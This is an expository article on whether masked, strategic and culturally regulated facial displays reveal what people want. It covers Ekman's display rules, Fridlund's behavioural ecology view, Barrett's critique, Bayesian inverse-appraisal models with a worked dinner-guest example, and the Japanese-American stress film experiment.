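# Masked, strategic and culturally regulated emotional displays as evidence of what people value

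## Emotions, appraisals and displays

An emotional display is the outward sign of an emotion in a person's face, voice or posture, whether or not the person feels that emotion. People use displays to work out what others want. For example, someone who smiles on hearing that a meeting is cancelled probably did not want to attend. This inference depends on displays reflecting how people privately evaluate events. But people often hide disappointment, feign delight and follow local customs about who may look angry at whom, and some have faces that move little whatever they feel. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how much a display can reveal under these conditions. The argument has practical consequences because companies now sell software for reading emotions from faces.

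### From an event to a face

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes the causal chain that people seem to have in mind when they reason about each other's feelings. In one example, Sally receives a job offer, which is the outcome. She evaluates it against her goals, beliefs and standards, a step psychologists call appraisal, and if she judges that it advances her career, she will probably feel happy. Her emotion then leads to a display (she smiles) and a deliberate action (she accepts). An observer can see the outcome, the display and the action, but has to infer the rest. Reasoning backwards from the event and the display to Sally's desires and beliefs is inverse appraisal, which Ong and colleagues call reverse appraisal.

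The same event can lead to different emotions because people appraise it differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, give the example of a poor exam result, which saddens a student who takes it as proof of failure but motivates one who sees a chance to improve. Appraisal also depends on expectations. Excellent reviews at work will surprise Sally only if she did not expect them, and a colleague who wrongly thinks she had advance notice will fail to predict her surprise. An observer can therefore misjudge Sally's emotions even when she hides nothing, by being wrong about what she knew or cared about.

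The same smile from Sally could reflect different kinds of wanting. She may merely like the moment, since being the chosen candidate is pleasant, and the pleasure may fade by evening. She may have a stable desire for the job, in which case she will be glad again tomorrow and will take steps to get it. Or the job may serve a value that she would endorse on reflection. She might enjoy the offer without wanting the post, or want the post badly while believing, after long thought, that she ought to stay near her ailing father. Repeated reactions and choices that involve sacrifice help to separate a desire from a passing pleasure, but only her considered judgement bears directly on what she endorses, and that judgement may go against her own reactions. The model that Ong and colleagues propose has a variable for desires but none for endorsed values.

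The chain also describes what observers believe. Ong and colleagues note that such beliefs need not match how emotions actually work. The main theories of facial displays disagree about whether emotions produce displays in this way.

### Ways of managing a display

*Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) holds that people manage most of the emotion they show in public according to display rules. Ekman (1993) defines these as a culture's prescriptions about who may show which emotions, to whom and when. The 1969 paper lists four things a display rule can require: intensifying the display, weakening it ("de-intensifying"), neutralising it, or masking it with a different emotion. It treats simulation separately, as one of a deceiver's two options, alongside inhibition.

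A guest who mildly likes a present but beams at the giver is intensifying his display of emotion. A woman who wins a promotion but smiles only slightly, because the colleague she beat is in the room, is weakening hers. In both cases the observer identifies the kind of emotion correctly but misjudges its strength. Someone who says "I'm overjoyed" when he is merely pleased has made a claim that others can hold against him, but no one can say exactly how broad a smile mild pleasure warrants.

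A card player who keeps a blank face on seeing a winning hand is neutralising, which is most like keeping quiet in speech. Unlike silence, which often goes unnoticed, a blank face is usually noticed. Ekman and Friesen remark that a frozen poker face is more conspicuous than tightly interlocked fingers.

Masking comes closer to a lie, since it conceals one emotion and displays another. Li and colleagues describe a scene in which a customer tells a shop employee that he is going to walk out with a pair of shoes. The employee is surprised and anxious, but he stays friendly and offers to find another size. He has to smile while anxiety is also affecting his face, whereas a person who says "I'm fine" has no competing sentence to suppress. Ekman and Friesen similarly say that a neutral expression will probably not hold back laughter for long, so people set the jaw or bite the lip instead.

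In pure simulation, a person displays an emotion while feeling none. For example, an office worker laughs at his manager's joke without finding it funny. The laugh resembles falsely saying "that's funny", but often neither person takes it as testimony. Ekman and Friesen describe two students who ask each other about their reactions after a hard exam, but tacitly agree to act cool and not probe each other's anxieties. Ekman and Friesen call this collaboration in maintaining a deception, and much everyday politeness works the same way.

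All five differ from verbal lying in two ways. The first is how the sign carries its meaning. Schiller (2021), in *The face and the faceness*, describes a companion paper from 1969 in which Ekman and Friesen contrast words, whose link to their meaning is arbitrary, with acts that look like what they signify and acts that are part of what they signify. A listener knows that someone can say "happy" without being happy, but an observer who takes a smile to be part of happiness treats it as evidence and may never consider whether to believe it.

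The other difference is control. A liar chooses words, but Ekman and Friesen argue that the face moves fast enough for a display to begin before the person is aware of it. Most readily visible expressions last under a second, often about half a second. They proposed that if the person cuts the display short, it may survive as a microexpression, a movement so brief that untrained observers usually miss it. They used the term leakage for displays that reveal withheld information in this way. They based this hypothesis largely on neuroanatomy and illustrated it with psychiatric interviews, and it doesn't establish how often leakage occurs. People can also follow display rules without intending to mislead anyone. They learn these rules while growing up, and Ekman later allowed that some people may follow them even when alone.

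### Coding what the face does

Researchers who study displays need a way to record them without presupposing what they mean. Ekman and Friesen catalogued the movements that facial muscles can produce and published the resulting scheme, the Facial Action Coding System, in 1978. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Emotional Communication*, counts 46 of these movements, called "action units", each with a number and a name such as "dimpler" or "cheek puffer". The important units for smiles are AU12, in which the zygomatic major muscle raises the lip corners, and AU6, in which the muscle around the eye raises the cheeks and crinkles the skin beside the eyes.

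A coder who writes down "6 + 12" has recorded that the cheeks and lip corners rose. Writing "happy" would be a further inference, and the code provides no evidence for it. The same textbook says that combinations of action units are reliably related to particular emotions, which later critics dispute. Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, reads AU6 and AU12 together as an ordinary smile plus a wince, a tightening around the eyes that any strong stimulus can cause, whether pleasant or not. In *Context Reconsidered*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett shows a close-up of a woman's face, then corrects the likely misreading by explaining that it is the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

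Automated coding does not remove the gap between displayed and felt emotion. In the usual method for modelling how people recognise emotion, as Ong and colleagues describe it, researchers represent the face, for instance in action units, collect human judgements about which emotion each face shows, and train a classifier on those judgements. Such a classifier predicts which emotion observers would see in a face. This is separate from whether the person felt the emotion, which the training data may not record.

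### Three theories of what a display is

Ekman sees a display as a readout of emotion that social norms can modify. His account, basic emotion theory, holds that each of a small set of emotions has an inborn program that moves the face in a characteristic way unless a social norm, called a display rule, interferes. The main argument for it is that peoples who could not have learned expressions from one another agree about them. Ekman and Friesen worked with a preliterate culture in New Guinea with no exposure to expressions in the media, and found agreement about which faces go with the death of a child, a fight, or seeing friends. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that they also asked people there to show how they would look if, say, their child had died, and that Americans recognised the poses with high accuracy. In *Are facial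 expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls coining the term "display rules" before his second trip, because even strong results would leave him to explain why able anthropologists such as Margaret Mead thought expressions varied by culture. A 1972 experiment with Japanese and American viewers of stressful films became the standard illustration of display rules.

Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018), object that the few tests of universality produced overall matching scores of only about 50 per cent. They add that Ekman's followers invoke display rules only when cultures differ, so that no result can count against the theory. This complaint is fair when researchers invent the rules after the fact, but it has less force when they state a rule in advance and then check whether people follow it.

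Fridlund, who had published with Ekman before he broke with the theory, proposed the behavioural ecology view as an alternative. It draws on the study of animal signals, which biologists had come to see as behaviour that serves the signaller's interests rather than as automatic readouts of inner states. Receivers learn to use these signals and also to distrust them. Fridlund thought the same was true of human faces. In his view, a smile invites play or affiliation, a scowl presses the other person to submit and a pout seeks help, and none of these displays has to express a feeling.

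If that is right, displays should depend on who is watching, and there is evidence that they do. Crivelli and Fridlund cite a study of bowlers, who smiled when they turned to face their friends and not when they made a strike. Only about 20 per cent of judo fighters who won medal matches showed the predicted happy smile, and among those who smiled, engagement with the audience was the better predictor. A defender of Ekman can reply that the bowlers were happy all along and only waited for company before smiling. In an experiment that addresses this objection more directly, participants left a laboratory to find a bright green, furnished room where there had been a bare corridor. Those with friends showed more facial "surprise" than those who were alone or with strangers, although they reported no more of it.

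Ekman and his colleagues objected to the theory on the grounds that people make faces even when alone. Fridlund answered that people who are alone still have others in mind, and showed that solitary participants smiled more when they believed a friend was taking part elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that imagined audiences affect smiling. But using them to explain all solitary expressions risks making the theory impossible to disprove, since one can always suppose that a person had an audience in mind, much as one can always suppose a display rule.

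The third position rests on a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The review tested whether six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) can be diagnosed from the faces people associate with them. Its criteria included reliability (how often people in a given emotion make the expected face), specificity (how far they make that face only in that emotion) and generalisability (whether both hold up across situations, individuals and cultures). It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face.

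The figures for reliability are low. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in an average of 22 per cent of emotional experiences. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry. Specificity matters as much. In a hypothetical crowd of 1,000, 100 people are angry and 25 of them scowl. If one in twenty of the other 900 also scowls, from concentration or bright sunlight, that adds 45 scowls, and an observer who takes every scowl for anger will be wrong nearly two times in three.

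Basic emotion theorists accept that faces vary and attribute this to display rules, emotion regulation, differences in facial muscles and measurement error. Some also think that critics test too narrow a target. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, count more than 20 emotions that people signal through patterns that unfold over time and involve more than the face, which a still photograph would miss. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, a study of tens of thousands of people in six countries, found 28 dimensions of facial expression whose meanings were 63 per cent preserved across those countries. This overlap is considerable, but the participants mimicked expressions and reported what they meant, so the result concerns shared understanding. It does not show how often angry people scowl, which an observer also needs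 to know to infer what someone wants from their face.

Each theory defines a misleading display differently. For Ekman, the shop employee's smile at the man who is about to steal the shoes is misleading because it covers anxiety, though a sharp observer might notice the anxiety leaking through. For Fridlund, a display is trustworthy if it predicts what the person will do next. The smile suggests that the employee will not confront the thief, and he does not, so the thief, who grows more confident and leaves with the shoes, has read him correctly. The smile would have been misleading if the employee had then blocked the door. For Barrett and colleagues, a smile has no fixed emotional meaning to misrepresent, so any error lies with an observer who took it for pleasure without considering the situation. By the same reasoning, someone whose face stays still at good news may not be hiding anything.

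## Inferring what someone wants from how they react

An observer who does consider the situation can learn more from a face than the person's mood. If Bob watches Sally unwrap a present and she looks both surprised and happy, he can conclude that she had not expected it and that she wanted it. Her face alone would not tell him that, and neither would the present. Ong and colleagues express this kind of inverse appraisal with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

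P(b,d | x,o) ∝ P(b,d) Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b,d,o)

Here b stands for the person's beliefs, d for their desires, o for the outcome of the event, x for the display and e for the emotion. The upright bar means "given". The left side is the probability that Sally has certain beliefs and desires, given her display and what happened to her. On the right, P(b,d) is the prior, the probability Bob gave that combination before she touched the parcel. P(e | b,d,o), the appraisal term, is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel a given emotion at that outcome. P(x | e) is the probability that someone who feels that emotion will show that display. Bob cannot see the emotion, so he multiplies the last two terms for each emotion Sally might be feeling and adds up the results (Σₑ). The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so Bob does the whole calculation for every combination of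 beliefs and desires, then scales the answers to add up to one.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists the questions that an appraisal answers, such as whether the person got what she wanted, who caused the event and how likely it was. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) asked people how someone would feel after winning various sums in a gambling game. Participants considered both the sum and how it compared with what the gambler could have expected, and they thought a shortfall would hurt more than an equal surplus would please.

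Researchers have studied the link between emotions and facial expressions less closely. In their later review, Ong and colleagues say that reading a face seems so easy that many researchers assume perfect emotion recognition in their models.

### What has to be true of the display

Someone who follows the formula is an "ideal observer", meaning that she draws the best conclusions possible from her evidence and assumptions. Her conclusions can still be wrong if her assumptions are false. Four of her assumptions concern the display.

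In the causal diagram behind the formula, the only arrow leading to the display comes from the emotion. So for a given emotion, nothing else about the situation should affect the facial expression. The bowlers who smiled mainly at their friends are a problem for this premise.

The term P(x | e) also doesn't depend on the person making the expression. It implies that the same delight is equally likely to produce a grin in an exuberant person, a reserved one, and someone whose facial muscles barely move.

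Even if everyone's face expressed emotion in the same way, the observer would still have to know how. She has only her own estimate of P(x | e), formed from the people she has met. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that people from different cultures read faces in systematically different ways. For example, East Asian participants tended to look at the eyes longer than Western participants did.

The remaining premise is that the person does not choose the display for its effect on the observer. The diagram separates displays from intentional actions, but Fridlund would count many smiles as intentional actions. If a buyer frowns at a carpet he badly wants, hoping to bring the price down, a seller who trusts the frown will infer that he doesn't want it.

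People may reason by the formula even if all four assumptions are false, but the assumptions matter a great deal to anyone who uses it to find out what a person wants.

### How well the formula describes observers

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people reason in this way, using two stories about a woman called Grace and her colleague John. In one, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route John often flies. In the other, she finds an unlabelled white powder at a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee. Both stories leave open whether Grace wants John to live or die. The first also leaves open whether she believes he was on the plane that crashed or on a safe one, and the second whether she thinks the powder is poison or sugar. Each story has eight versions, because there are two possible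 desires, two beliefs and two outcomes (John lives or dies). Participants learned the outcome, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction to it, and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was.

The model used ratings from other participants. One group rated how plausible each combination of beliefs and desires was before Grace reacted, and another rated how plausible each facial expression was given each combination. For the powder story, participants also rated how likely she was to put the powder in the coffee in each case. The researchers multiplied these ratings as Bayes' rule requires and compared the results with the judgments of people who had seen only Grace's behaviour and the outcome. Across the main experiments, the correlations ranged from 0.950 to 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect match.

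Simpler models did worse. When the researchers left out Grace's face and kept only her action, the correlations fell to between 0.085 and 0.528. A model that linked features of the events to mental states by statistical association, without representing causes, had a median correlation of 0.58 on new cases, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

From a single reaction to the plane crash, participants could tell what Grace wanted but usually not what she had believed. They did much better when they also saw her face before she knew John's fate. A change from happy to unhappy implied that she had expected something else. In the powder story, however, her action could mislead them. In one version, Grace wants John to live but gives him powder she thinks is poison, then looks pleased and surprised when he survives. Participants who saw only this final reaction decided that she had thought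 the powder was sugar, apparently because they found it hard to believe that someone who wished John well would knowingly poison him. Wu and colleagues point out that people sometimes act against their desires, for instance because of coercion or addiction.

Unlike the formula above, their model goes straight from beliefs and desires to the face, with no separate step for the emotion. Ong and colleagues describe this as assuming perfect emotion recognition. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people with shared cultural knowledge can read some emotion from a face in a clear context, and they leave masking, pressure to conceal and cultural differences to later research.

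The close fit means that the model predicts what observers will conclude, not that their conclusions are true. Grace is a fictional character, and the researchers made her faces by blending photographs on the assumption that she would look pleased if she got what she wanted. Participants who "recovered" her desires were therefore agreeing with the researchers about how desires show on a face. The correlation was still 0.908 for short films of a professional actor who did not know the hypotheses, but he was posing too. A real Grace who had just murdered a colleague would have good reason to look horrified, and an observer who trusted her face would wrongly think she was innocent.

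*Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, a later test of the 2015 model, also raises some doubt about that model's description of observers. It found that people combine faces with situations only to a limited degree, which varies between emotions and individuals.

### Real reactions on a game show

To test whether observers read reactions correctly, researchers need reactions to real events whose outcomes are known. *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions* (Houlihan, Ong and colleagues, 2022) used reactions from the British television show Golden Balls. At the end of each episode, two contestants try to persuade each other to share a jackpot, and then each secretly chooses to "split" or "steal". If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The researchers made 88 silent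 five-second clips, each showing one player just before and after the choices were revealed, with 22 for each of the four possible outcomes. The jackpots averaged about $25,600, so the players had good reason to care.

After learning the rules, 93 observers watched all the clips and guessed what both players had chosen. They were right 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They did best on players who had both shared, at 54.1 per cent. When both players had tried to steal, observers got only 15.9 per cent right, well below chance, and mostly thought the players had shared the money. On these clips, they were less accurate when they felt surest. They also mistook successful thieves for victims more often than they recognised them as thieves.

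The researchers asked a second group which emotions players would feel in each situation, and a third group which emotions the players in the clips seemed to feel. A Bayesian model that combined the two sets of answers closely matched the observers' guesses, including these errors. Its agreement with them was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was right 33.9 per cent of the time, about as often as they were. A model of observers who know what reactions to each outcome really look like reached only 0.65. So people seem to reason from emotions to causes much as Ong and colleagues propose, but in this case that reasoning gave them wrong answers. Players who had both tried to steal looked, to observers, the way people expect players to look when they have shared.

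Some of the players may have been smiling because they had just been caught out on national television. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that players may have muted or exaggerated their reactions because they knew they had an audience. The researchers consider this a strength of the study, because people usually have to read each other's reactions when others are present.

The observers behind the 36.6 per cent figure had to guess the event, and hardly anyone doubted that the players wanted the money. In inverse appraisal the observer knows the event and infers the desire, so the figure does not measure its accuracy. But both tasks depend on the same link between emotion and face, and the observers could not reliably tell players who had won money from players who had won nothing. If observers can learn so little from faces about a prize of thousands, they should be cautious about inferring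 from a face that someone likes something smaller, at least when the person is performing for an audience.

### A guest tastes a dish

An invented example can show how far a wrong likelihood can mislead an observer. A host serves a new dish and watches her guest take the first bite. Beforehand, she thinks it equally probable that he will like or dislike it. She assumes that guests smile with probability 0.9 if they like a dish and 0.1 if they do not. (Both figures already include the sum over emotions.) Because the prior odds are even, they cancel out, so if he smiles, her probability that he likes the dish is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.90.

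If the guest is polite and would smile with probability 0.8 at a dish he disliked, the probability that he liked this one is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 0.53. The host is 90 per cent sure that he liked it, but his smile should hardly have changed her estimate.

A reserved guest misleads the host in a different way. Suppose he smiles with probability 0.3 if he likes the dish and 0.05 if he does not, and that this time he does not smile. The probability that he likes it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), or 0.42, only a little below even. But the host, using her usual figures, calculates it as 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10.

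| Guest | Smiles if he likes it | Smiles if he dislikes it | Probability he likes it, after a smile | Probability he likes it, after no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the host assumes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Polite | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Reserved | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

If the reserved guest did smile, the host would be only slightly wrong, since she would put the probability that he liked the dish at 0.90 when the correct value is 0.86. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a guest is to smile at a dish he likes than at one he dislikes. The reserved guest, who seldom smiles, is six times as likely, while the polite guest, who smiles at nearly everything, is barely more likely, so the reserved guest's smile is much better evidence.

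The host's mistake gets worse as she gets to know her guests. Suppose she serves a guest the dish repeatedly, and that his reactions are independent of each other given whether he likes it. We can track her opinion most easily with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that he likes the dish. This is zero at even odds and negative when she thinks he probably dislikes it, and each new reaction adds to it or subtracts from it.

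The host assumes that a smile multiplies the odds that a guest likes the dish by nine, which adds 2.20 to her log-odds, and that a blank face subtracts 2.20. A reserved guest who likes the dish smiles three times in ten, so each of his reactions changes her log-odds by an average of (0.3 × 2.20) − (0.7 × 2.20), or about −0.88. If she used the right likelihoods for him, a smile would add 1.79 and a blank face would subtract only 0.31, for an average change of about +0.32.

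The host expects people who like the dish to smile at a rate of 0.9 and people who don't to smile at a rate of 0.1. After ten servings and three smiles, she puts the odds at 6,561 to 1 that her guest dislikes the dish. He actually likes it, and the right likelihoods would give odds of about 25 to 1 that he does. More dinners will make her surer that he dislikes it, because his smiling rate of 0.3 is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9.

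When a polite guest dislikes the dish, her log-odds that he loves it rise by about 1.32 per reaction, so she becomes certain that he does. If she knew the right likelihoods, she would avoid this error but still learn very slowly. She would need about fifty reactions, on average, to reach even ten-to-one odds that he dislikes it.

Real reactions are seldom independent, which makes it even harder to infer what someone wants. A guest who decides to be polite about the first serving will probably be polite about the last, so ten smiles from him may be little better evidence than one.

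### Repairing the likelihood

The host's mistake is to use one likelihood for everybody. A better version of the formula lets the display depend on more than the emotion:

P(b,d | x,o,u,n,i) ∝ P(b,d) Σₑ P(x | e,u,n,i) P(e | b,d,o)

The new letters stand for the audience (u), the norm that applies in the setting (n) and the individual showing the emotion (i). The rest of the formula is unchanged, on the simplifying assumption that these three affect how an emotion shows but not what the person wants or feels. If the polite guest smiles at everything in company but grimaces over the same dish alone in his kitchen, u and n have changed. His brother, who keeps a straight face in both places, differs from him in i.

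A mask may also reveal what the audience wants to see, as Wu and Schulz (2019) point out in *Understanding Social Display Rules*. When the display is a tactic, as with the man who frowns at the carpet, the repaired display term must also include the desire d, because his frown depends on how much he wants the carpet.

The host often won't know what sort of guest she has, but she can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks a guest is equally likely to be expressive, as she had always assumed, or reserved. A single blank face now lowers her probability that he likes the dish to 0.30 instead of 0.10. After ten servings and three smiles, she is about 80 per cent sure that he likes it. She has also learned that he is probably reserved, because an expressive guest who liked the dish would almost never smile so little. She takes longer to reach firm conclusions, but she no longer becomes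 certain of something false.

### Weak preferences and still faces

This works because the two kinds of guest differ in a way the host can eventually detect. Suppose there is also a third kind, mildly polite, who smiles with probability 0.3 at dishes he dislikes. A reserved guest smiles with the same probability at dishes he likes, so any sequence of smiles and blank faces is equally probable from either. The host now has what statisticians call an identification problem. However many dinners she gives, her opinion about which of these two guests she is feeding will depend entirely on what she thought at the start.

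The host has the same difficulty judging how strong a preference is. As a simple model, let the probability of a smile be the strength of the guest's liking multiplied by his expressivity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A liking of 0.9 with an expressivity of one third gives a probability of 0.3, and so does a liking of 0.3 with an expressivity of 1. Even if the host estimates this probability precisely, she can't tell from it whether the guest has a strong liking that he rarely shows or a weak one that he shows readily.

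Wu, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Joint inferences of belief and desire from facial expressions*, compare inferring both a belief and a desire from a single action to solving one equation with two unknowns. They suggest that the person's emotional reaction can help. For example, when a woman looks up as a man approaches, a smile suggests that she knows and likes him, a frown that she knows and dislikes him, and no reaction that she does not know him. But the observer also needs to know how expressive she is, which is a third unknown, because if she is reserved, she may greet even an old friend with a blank look.

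The host can learn more by watching the guest eat other dishes. If his tendency to show his feelings stays the same and he smiles at the soup three times as often as at the fish, then he prefers the soup, however expressive he is. She can plan a menu for him on that basis. She still cannot tell whether he loves both dishes or is nearly indifferent to them, or whether he wants the last slice of cake more than the livelier guest beside him does. Giving it to whoever looks keener will favour expressive people.

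To get further, she needs evidence that does not depend on his expressivity in the same way. She could watch him react to something she already knows he likes. If he has chosen the same pudding every birthday for twenty years and smiles at it only a third of the time, she learns that he can like something and often not smile at it. To allow for politeness, she also needs to see how he reacts to something she knows he dislikes, and she has to make both observations in the same sort of company as at the dinner.

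His choices are also evidence of what he wants. Whether he crosses town to a restaurant that serves the dish, and pays for it, has little to do with how expressive his face is. The model that Wu and colleagues tested has a separate term for actions, and when Grace's action fitted what she wanted, it allowed participants to work out her beliefs from a single reaction. An action can also mislead, as hers did when participants decided that she must have thought the poison was sugar. A polite guest may accept a second helping for the same reason that he smiled at the first, so his choice is better evidence if he makes it when the host is absent and has to give something up to make it.

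## Display rules and the Japanese-American stress film experiment

A guest who smiles at a dish he dislikes is usually following a display rule he learned growing up. A complete rule specifies what to do with the face, in addition to the person, emotion, audience and occasion in Ekman's definition. For example, colleagues may expect an employee to cover his disgust with a smile when his manager makes a distasteful proposal in a meeting.

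Unlike a display rule, a habit does not depend on who is present. Someone who bites his lip when he concentrates does it in any company, and nobody would reproach him for stopping. Personal style also stays much the same from one audience to another. A woman who seldom smiles at anyone, even her own children, has low expressivity, while one who stops smiling only when her manager walks in is probably following a rule. Personal style and display rules are easy to confuse because not everyone in a culture follows its rules. Matsumoto, in *Cultural Influences on Facial Expressions of Emotion*, treats a display rule as a description of what is typical, from which individuals and families may differ considerably.

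Some norms concern what to feel, not what to show. A mourner who thinks he ought to grieve may try to make himself sad, and if he succeeds, an observer who sees grief in his face is right. A mourner who thinks he ought to look sad can do so without feeling sad. Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, accordingly lists people's attitudes towards having an emotion separately from display rules.

According to Crivelli and Fridlund's *Inside-Out*, Ekman and Friesen originally proposed that a display rule alters the signal to the facial muscles before they contract, so the unmodified expression may never appear. Crivelli and Fridlund complain that later researchers have mostly studied something different, by asking people which displays their culture permits. Researchers have to film people's faces to find out whether they follow such rules.

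### The experiment, phase by phase

In January 1972, Ekman sent a final report, *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, to the American defence research agency that sponsored his work. The report identified how cultures produce an overlay that can conceal universal expressions as "the major untapped problem". That year, Wallace Friesen completed a dissertation on the problem under Ekman's supervision, *Cultural differences in facial expressions in a social situation*. Friesen never published it, and psychologists know its experiment mainly from Ekman's summaries.

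The participants were male students in Tokyo and California. Ekman says he and Friesen chose Japan because its people had a popular reputation for inscrutability, which they hoped to explain by a rule about masking negative emotions in front of an authority figure. Each student watched a neutral travelogue and stressful films, which included surgery and accidents, while a hidden camera recorded his face. Coders who did not know which film was playing scored the recordings with the Facial Affect Scoring Technique, which predates the Facial Action Coding System.

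When the students were alone, the two groups made nearly the same facial movements at the same points in the films. Matsumoto lists the shared expressions as disgust, fear and sadness. About 20 per cent of the students showed no facial activity, and Ekman reports that this share was the same in both countries.

Observers in both countries also watched the recordings and guessed which kind of film each student was seeing. Japanese and American observers made very similar judgments, whichever country the student came from. Ekman recognised that this did not prove the students' faces matched, because observers could have identified the stressful film from disgust in the Japanese and sadness in the Americans. He relied on the coded movements to rule that out.

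Accounts of what happened next differ. Matsumoto describes only one further phase. The students watched the stressful films again with a scientist present, and the Japanese "invariably" masked their negative emotions with smiles. Ekman claims only that the Japanese did so more than the Americans. He also acknowledges a phase that Matsumoto leaves out, which Crivelli and Fridlund, drawing on the dissertation, describe differently.

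| Phase | Crivelli and Fridlund | Ekman | Matsumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Student watches alone; same faces | Student watches alone; same faces | Student watches alone; same faces |
| Middle | Student watches with an experimenter; same faces | Interviewer questions student after the films; same faces | Not mentioned |
| Last | Interviewer questions student during a replay; different faces | Student watches stressful films with the interviewer present; different faces | Student watches stressful films with a scientist present; different faces |

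The two sides therefore agree that the cultural difference appeared only in the last phase, when a film was playing and an authority figure, a graduate student the researchers had dressed in a white coat, was in the room. Crivelli and Fridlund accuse Ekman of repeatedly leaving out the middle phase, and they date his admission of it to 2017. But Ekman's 1999 chapter already describes that phase, in a reply to Fridlund's 1994 criticisms.

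The disagreement about the middle phase affects how we should interpret the result. If the students were watching the films beside an experimenter, as Crivelli and Fridlund say, the Japanese had reactions to hide from him but made the same faces as the Americans, which would be a failed prediction. If they were only answering questions, as Ekman says, they may have had little to hide. He argues that the interview did not arouse strong negative emotions and was not meant to.

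### Did both groups feel the same?

The standard argument from these results has four premises:

1. The films aroused the same emotions in both groups, with or without company.
2. Someone watching alone follows no display rule, so the matching faces were unmodified expressions of those emotions.
3. The Japanese students' smiles in company covered negative emotions that they still felt.
4. They had learned to do this from their culture.

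If all four are true, the experiment caught a display rule in operation. Fridlund has attacked each of them.

The students answered questions afterwards about how they had felt, but Ekman and Friesen never analysed the answers. Ekman's reason is that a rule which made the Japanese hide negative emotions from an authority figure would also make them play down those emotions on a questionnaire he handed them. As evidence that both groups felt the same emotions, he cites the psychologist Richard Lazarus and his colleagues, who had found the same physiological responses to these films in Japanese and American viewers.

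Ekman's suspicion of the questionnaires is reasonable, but it leaves him without a measure of emotion in the most important phase. Lazarus's results concern the films, and they cannot establish what Friesen's students felt once a scientist in a white coat had joined them. Crivelli and Fridlund point out that Japanese and American students probably differed in their attitudes to authority, to taking part in experiments, and to watching a film in company. Any of these differences could have changed the emotion as well as the facial expression. If the scientist's presence reassured the Japanese students that the surgery film was a serious exercise and nothing to be upset about, they would have felt less disgust, and their faces would have shown this accurately. Culture would still explain the difference, but by changing how they appraised the film.

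### Masks and manners

Even if the students still felt disgust, their smiles may not have been masking it. According to Crivelli and Fridlund, the interviewer was talking to them while the film played, and people often smile at someone who is talking to them. Even *American Japanese Culture Differences in Attributions of Personality* (1993), which endorses the idea of display rules, notes that smiles can convey greeting, acceptance or appeasement. Fridlund objects that dividing smiles into felt and false ones treats ordinary courtesy as dishonesty.

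The best evidence for masking is that the Japanese students showed fewer negative expressions as well as more smiles. Politeness alone would add smiles but not necessarily reduce grimaces. However, the Japanese students may have grimaced less because they looked at the interviewer more while answering questions and so saw less of the surgery. Friesen could have separated these explanations by having the interviewer also sit with students during a pleasant film. If the students had smiled just as often then, those smiles could hardly have been masking disgust.

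Crivelli and Fridlund object more broadly that nobody can tell whether a face began as an expression of disgust that a rule then modified. They know of no way to detect the modification before the movement reaches the face. This is a fair criticism of Ekman's proposed neural mechanism. It is a weaker objection to the everyday idea of masking, which requires only that a person feels one emotion and displays another because others are present.

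They also doubt that anyone can trace a facial expression to culture rather than biology. Ekman cites an experiment by Camras and colleagues in which Japanese and American infants made the same faces when researchers restrained their arms, although the Americans reacted sooner. This makes it more likely that the difference between the adults was learned, but the students may have learned different attitudes to authority as well as different rules about facial expressions.

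### Alone in the laboratory

Ekman used the solitary phase as a baseline. Crivelli and Fridlund quote him as writing in 1984 that no display rules operated in private, and that the students' expressions there were therefore the universal, evolved ones. Fridlund's experiments on smiling cast doubt on this assumption.

When Fridlund began *Sociality and solitary smiling* (1991), he knew of no published research on implicit audiences, his term for people who are elsewhere or only imagined. He chose to study smiles partly because measuring them takes few resources. He later summarised this line of work as showing that a friend's presence in the room affected how much participants smiled, as did merely believing that a friend was taking part elsewhere. He and his colleagues also found a difference between participants who imagined social scenes and those who imagined non-social ones.

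Other researchers have since replicated the effect of implicit audiences and extended it to displays other than smiles. They also found that friends can increase a display while strangers reduce it. This fits older studies that Matsumoto cites in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules* (1990), in which another person's presence made people less expressive. An observer therefore cannot adjust for the presence of others by assuming that it always increases or always reduces expression.

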